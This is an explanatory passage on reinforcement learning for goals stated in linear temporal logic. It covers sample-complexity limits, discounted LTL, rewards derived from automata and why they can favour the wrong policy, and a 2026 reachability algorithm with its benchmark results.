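Knowing which transitions are possible is not always enough, though. Suppose that pulling a lever can lead to either the goal or a trap, each with a tiny unknown probability. The chance of eventually reaching the goal depends on the ratio of these probabilities, which the agent can't estimate until it has seen several pulls lead to the goal or the trap. Fu and Topcu's bound on the number of samples also grows with a time horizon, which Yang and colleagues describe as the time the environment takes to reach a steady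 state. The agent usually doesn't know this time either.

Another option is to stop promising a particular precision. The algorithm in the 2019 paper *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* can run for as long as the user allows and then return a policy with a limit on how far that policy may be from the best one, though the limit may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

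### Discounting the words "always" and "eventually"

Researchers can also change the goal. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) attaches a discount factor λ below 1 to each temporal operator in LTL. "Eventually at the goal" is worth λⁿ if the agent first reaches the goal at step n, and 0 if it never does. "Always working" is worth 1 − λⁿ if the first breakdown comes at step n, and 1 if there is none. The paper proves that goals in this logic can be learned without knowing the transition probabilities.

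Discounting turns the goal of never breaking down into the goal of delaying a breakdown. With λ = 0.99, a machine that breaks at step 500 still earns 0.993 out of a maximum of 1.

Discounting can also change which policy is best. In 2021, Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward gives the right policy for reaching a target in every environment. A calculation similar to their proof shows why. Suppose an agent can choose between two routes. The quick route reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. The slow route leads to a waiting room at step 1, then reaches the goal with probability p at each later step. The slow route always succeeds eventually, so it is better for the original goal.

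| Discount factor | Value of the quick route | Value of the slow route if p = 0.01 | Value of the slow route if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.493 | 0.089 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.908 | 0.499 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.909 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent wrongly chooses the quick route whether p is 0.01 or 0.001. At 0.999, it chooses correctly if p is 0.01 but not if p is 0.001. At 0.9999, it chooses correctly for both values but would still choose wrongly if p were 0.0001. Every discount factor below 1 fails for some p, and the agent doesn't know p.

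Combining discounted goals can produce behaviour that nobody explicitly asked for. Alur and colleagues consider an agent with the goals "always in the room" and "eventually outside". In ordinary LTL, no history meets both. In the discounted version, "and" takes the lower of the two values, so leaving after k steps is worth the lower of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ, where λ is the discount factor. The best time to leave is when both are close to 1/2, so it depends only on λ. It is after 7 steps if λ is 0.9, 69 if λ is 0.99, and 693 if λ is 0.999.

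The agent needs memory to count these steps. If every operator has the same discount factor, finite memory is always enough, and an automaton that outputs discounted rewards can express the goal. If the factors differ, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. In 2023, researchers did not know whether an algorithm could always compute an optimal policy in this case, even when the transition probabilities were known.

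Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a related logic in 2017, in which each operator expires at random. "Eventually at the goal" then means reaching the goal before the operator expires. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that goals in this logic are learnable too. Their proof uses the fact that if all the operators expire at the same step, nothing after it matters. If each operator expires with probability 0.1 per step, the horizon they need for a margin of 0.01 is 44 steps for one operator, 459 for two and 4,603 for three, so complicated goals can require many samples.

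A fixed deadline is simpler than discounting, but it can make different goals equivalent. If every history ends after the same number of steps, "press infinitely often" and "press at every step from some point on" both mean "press at the last step".

### Rewards derived from automata

A popular approach states the goal in LTL but trains the agent on rewards derived from it. Software translates the goal into an automaton similar to the ones Alpern and Schneider used, and the agent receives a reward whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state. Any standard learning method can then look for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

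Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed such a method in 2014, but Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues found in 2019 that its translation was wrong for some goals. Later methods use a different kind of automaton. In a 2020 scheme by Alper Bozkurt and colleagues, each accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁. Every other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ₂. If the agent reaches a target after n steps, these rewards add up to γ₂ⁿ. Discounted LTL gives the same value, so the table above also shows how the choice of γ₂ affects the agent.

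The other factor, γ₁, matters for goals that require repetition. Suppose the goal is to press a button infinitely often and γ₂ is 1, as in another scheme from 2020. An agent that presses m times and then stops earns 1 − γ₁ᵐ. With γ₁ = 0.99, stopping after 1,000 presses earns 0.99996, while pressing forever earns 1. An algorithm that finds only near-optimal policies may return the one that stops, even though it fails the original goal completely.

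For any given environment, the best policy for Bozkurt's rewards is also best for the LTL goal if the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ are close enough to 1. But how close they need to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, programmers choose high values and hope they are high enough. Yang and colleagues proved that the goal these rewards define is learnable for any fixed γ₁ and γ₂ below 1. An agent can therefore learn this substitute goal reliably, but nobody can be sure that the resulting policy is best for the LTL goal.

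Alur and colleagues considered whether a better translation could avoid this. Long-run average rewards work for safety goals and for reaching a target, since the agent can earn 1 at every step after it arrives, but they do not themselves meet the PAC standard. Alur and colleagues also proved that if a translation from safety goals to discounted rewards takes at most one real step for each simulated one, it cannot guarantee that near-optimal policies for the rewards are near-optimal for the goal.

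*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a more general construction of these rewards that allows flexibility in their values and discounting. The 2021 theorems still apply, so without extra knowledge of the environment, no such method can guarantee a good policy for every LTL goal after a fixed number of samples.

### Learning without a deadline

A weaker guarantee is that the agent's policies will approach the best one if it keeps learning forever. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could guarantee this for all LTL goals. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Le and colleagues with the first such algorithm. The algorithm translates the goal into long-run average rewards and solves a series of discounted problems with discount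 factors that approach 1.

Palasamudram and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with probability 1, their algorithm produces only optimal policies from some point on. The algorithm learns to reach a target, and this is enough for other LTL goals too. An agent can first find the states from which it can meet the goal with probability 1, and then maximise its chance of reaching one of them. Finding those states requires knowing only which transitions are possible.

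The algorithm guesses the lower limit on transition probabilities and keeps reducing its guess:

1. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a risk of failure of at most 1/2ᵏ if the assumption is true.
2. The assumption may be false at first, but it becomes true at some stage and stays true.
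3. The algorithm considers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be optimal.
4. The risks of failure add up to a finite total. By a standard theorem of probability, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail.

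For example, if the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.01, the guarantee starts at stage 10, and the chance of any failure from then on is at most about 0.2%. But the agent knows neither number, so it cannot tell when the guarantee has started. The promise that only finitely many stages fail is itself a liveness goal, which no finite record of the agent's learning can confirm or refute.

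Palasamudram and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the gap, but it is very pessimistic. For an environment with three states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 1/10, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which corresponds to stage 58. Their lower bound on the chance that a single run includes the rarest transition also shrinks exponentially with the number of states, so the number of runs required in theory can be enormous.

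The algorithm did much better in tests, after Palasamudram and colleagues made some practical changes to it. They ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours per run. The success rate of its policies settled at stage 2 in the median case and at stage 2.3 on average. One benchmark did not test the algorithm, because the best possible chance of reaching the target was 0 and so every policy was optimal.

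The algorithm also computes upper and lower bounds on the highest achievable probability of success, and these bounds took much longer to converge than the policy did. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal by stage 2, but the bounds only began to converge around stage 16. A user who waited for the bounds to meet before trusting the policy would have kept training it long after it stopped improving.
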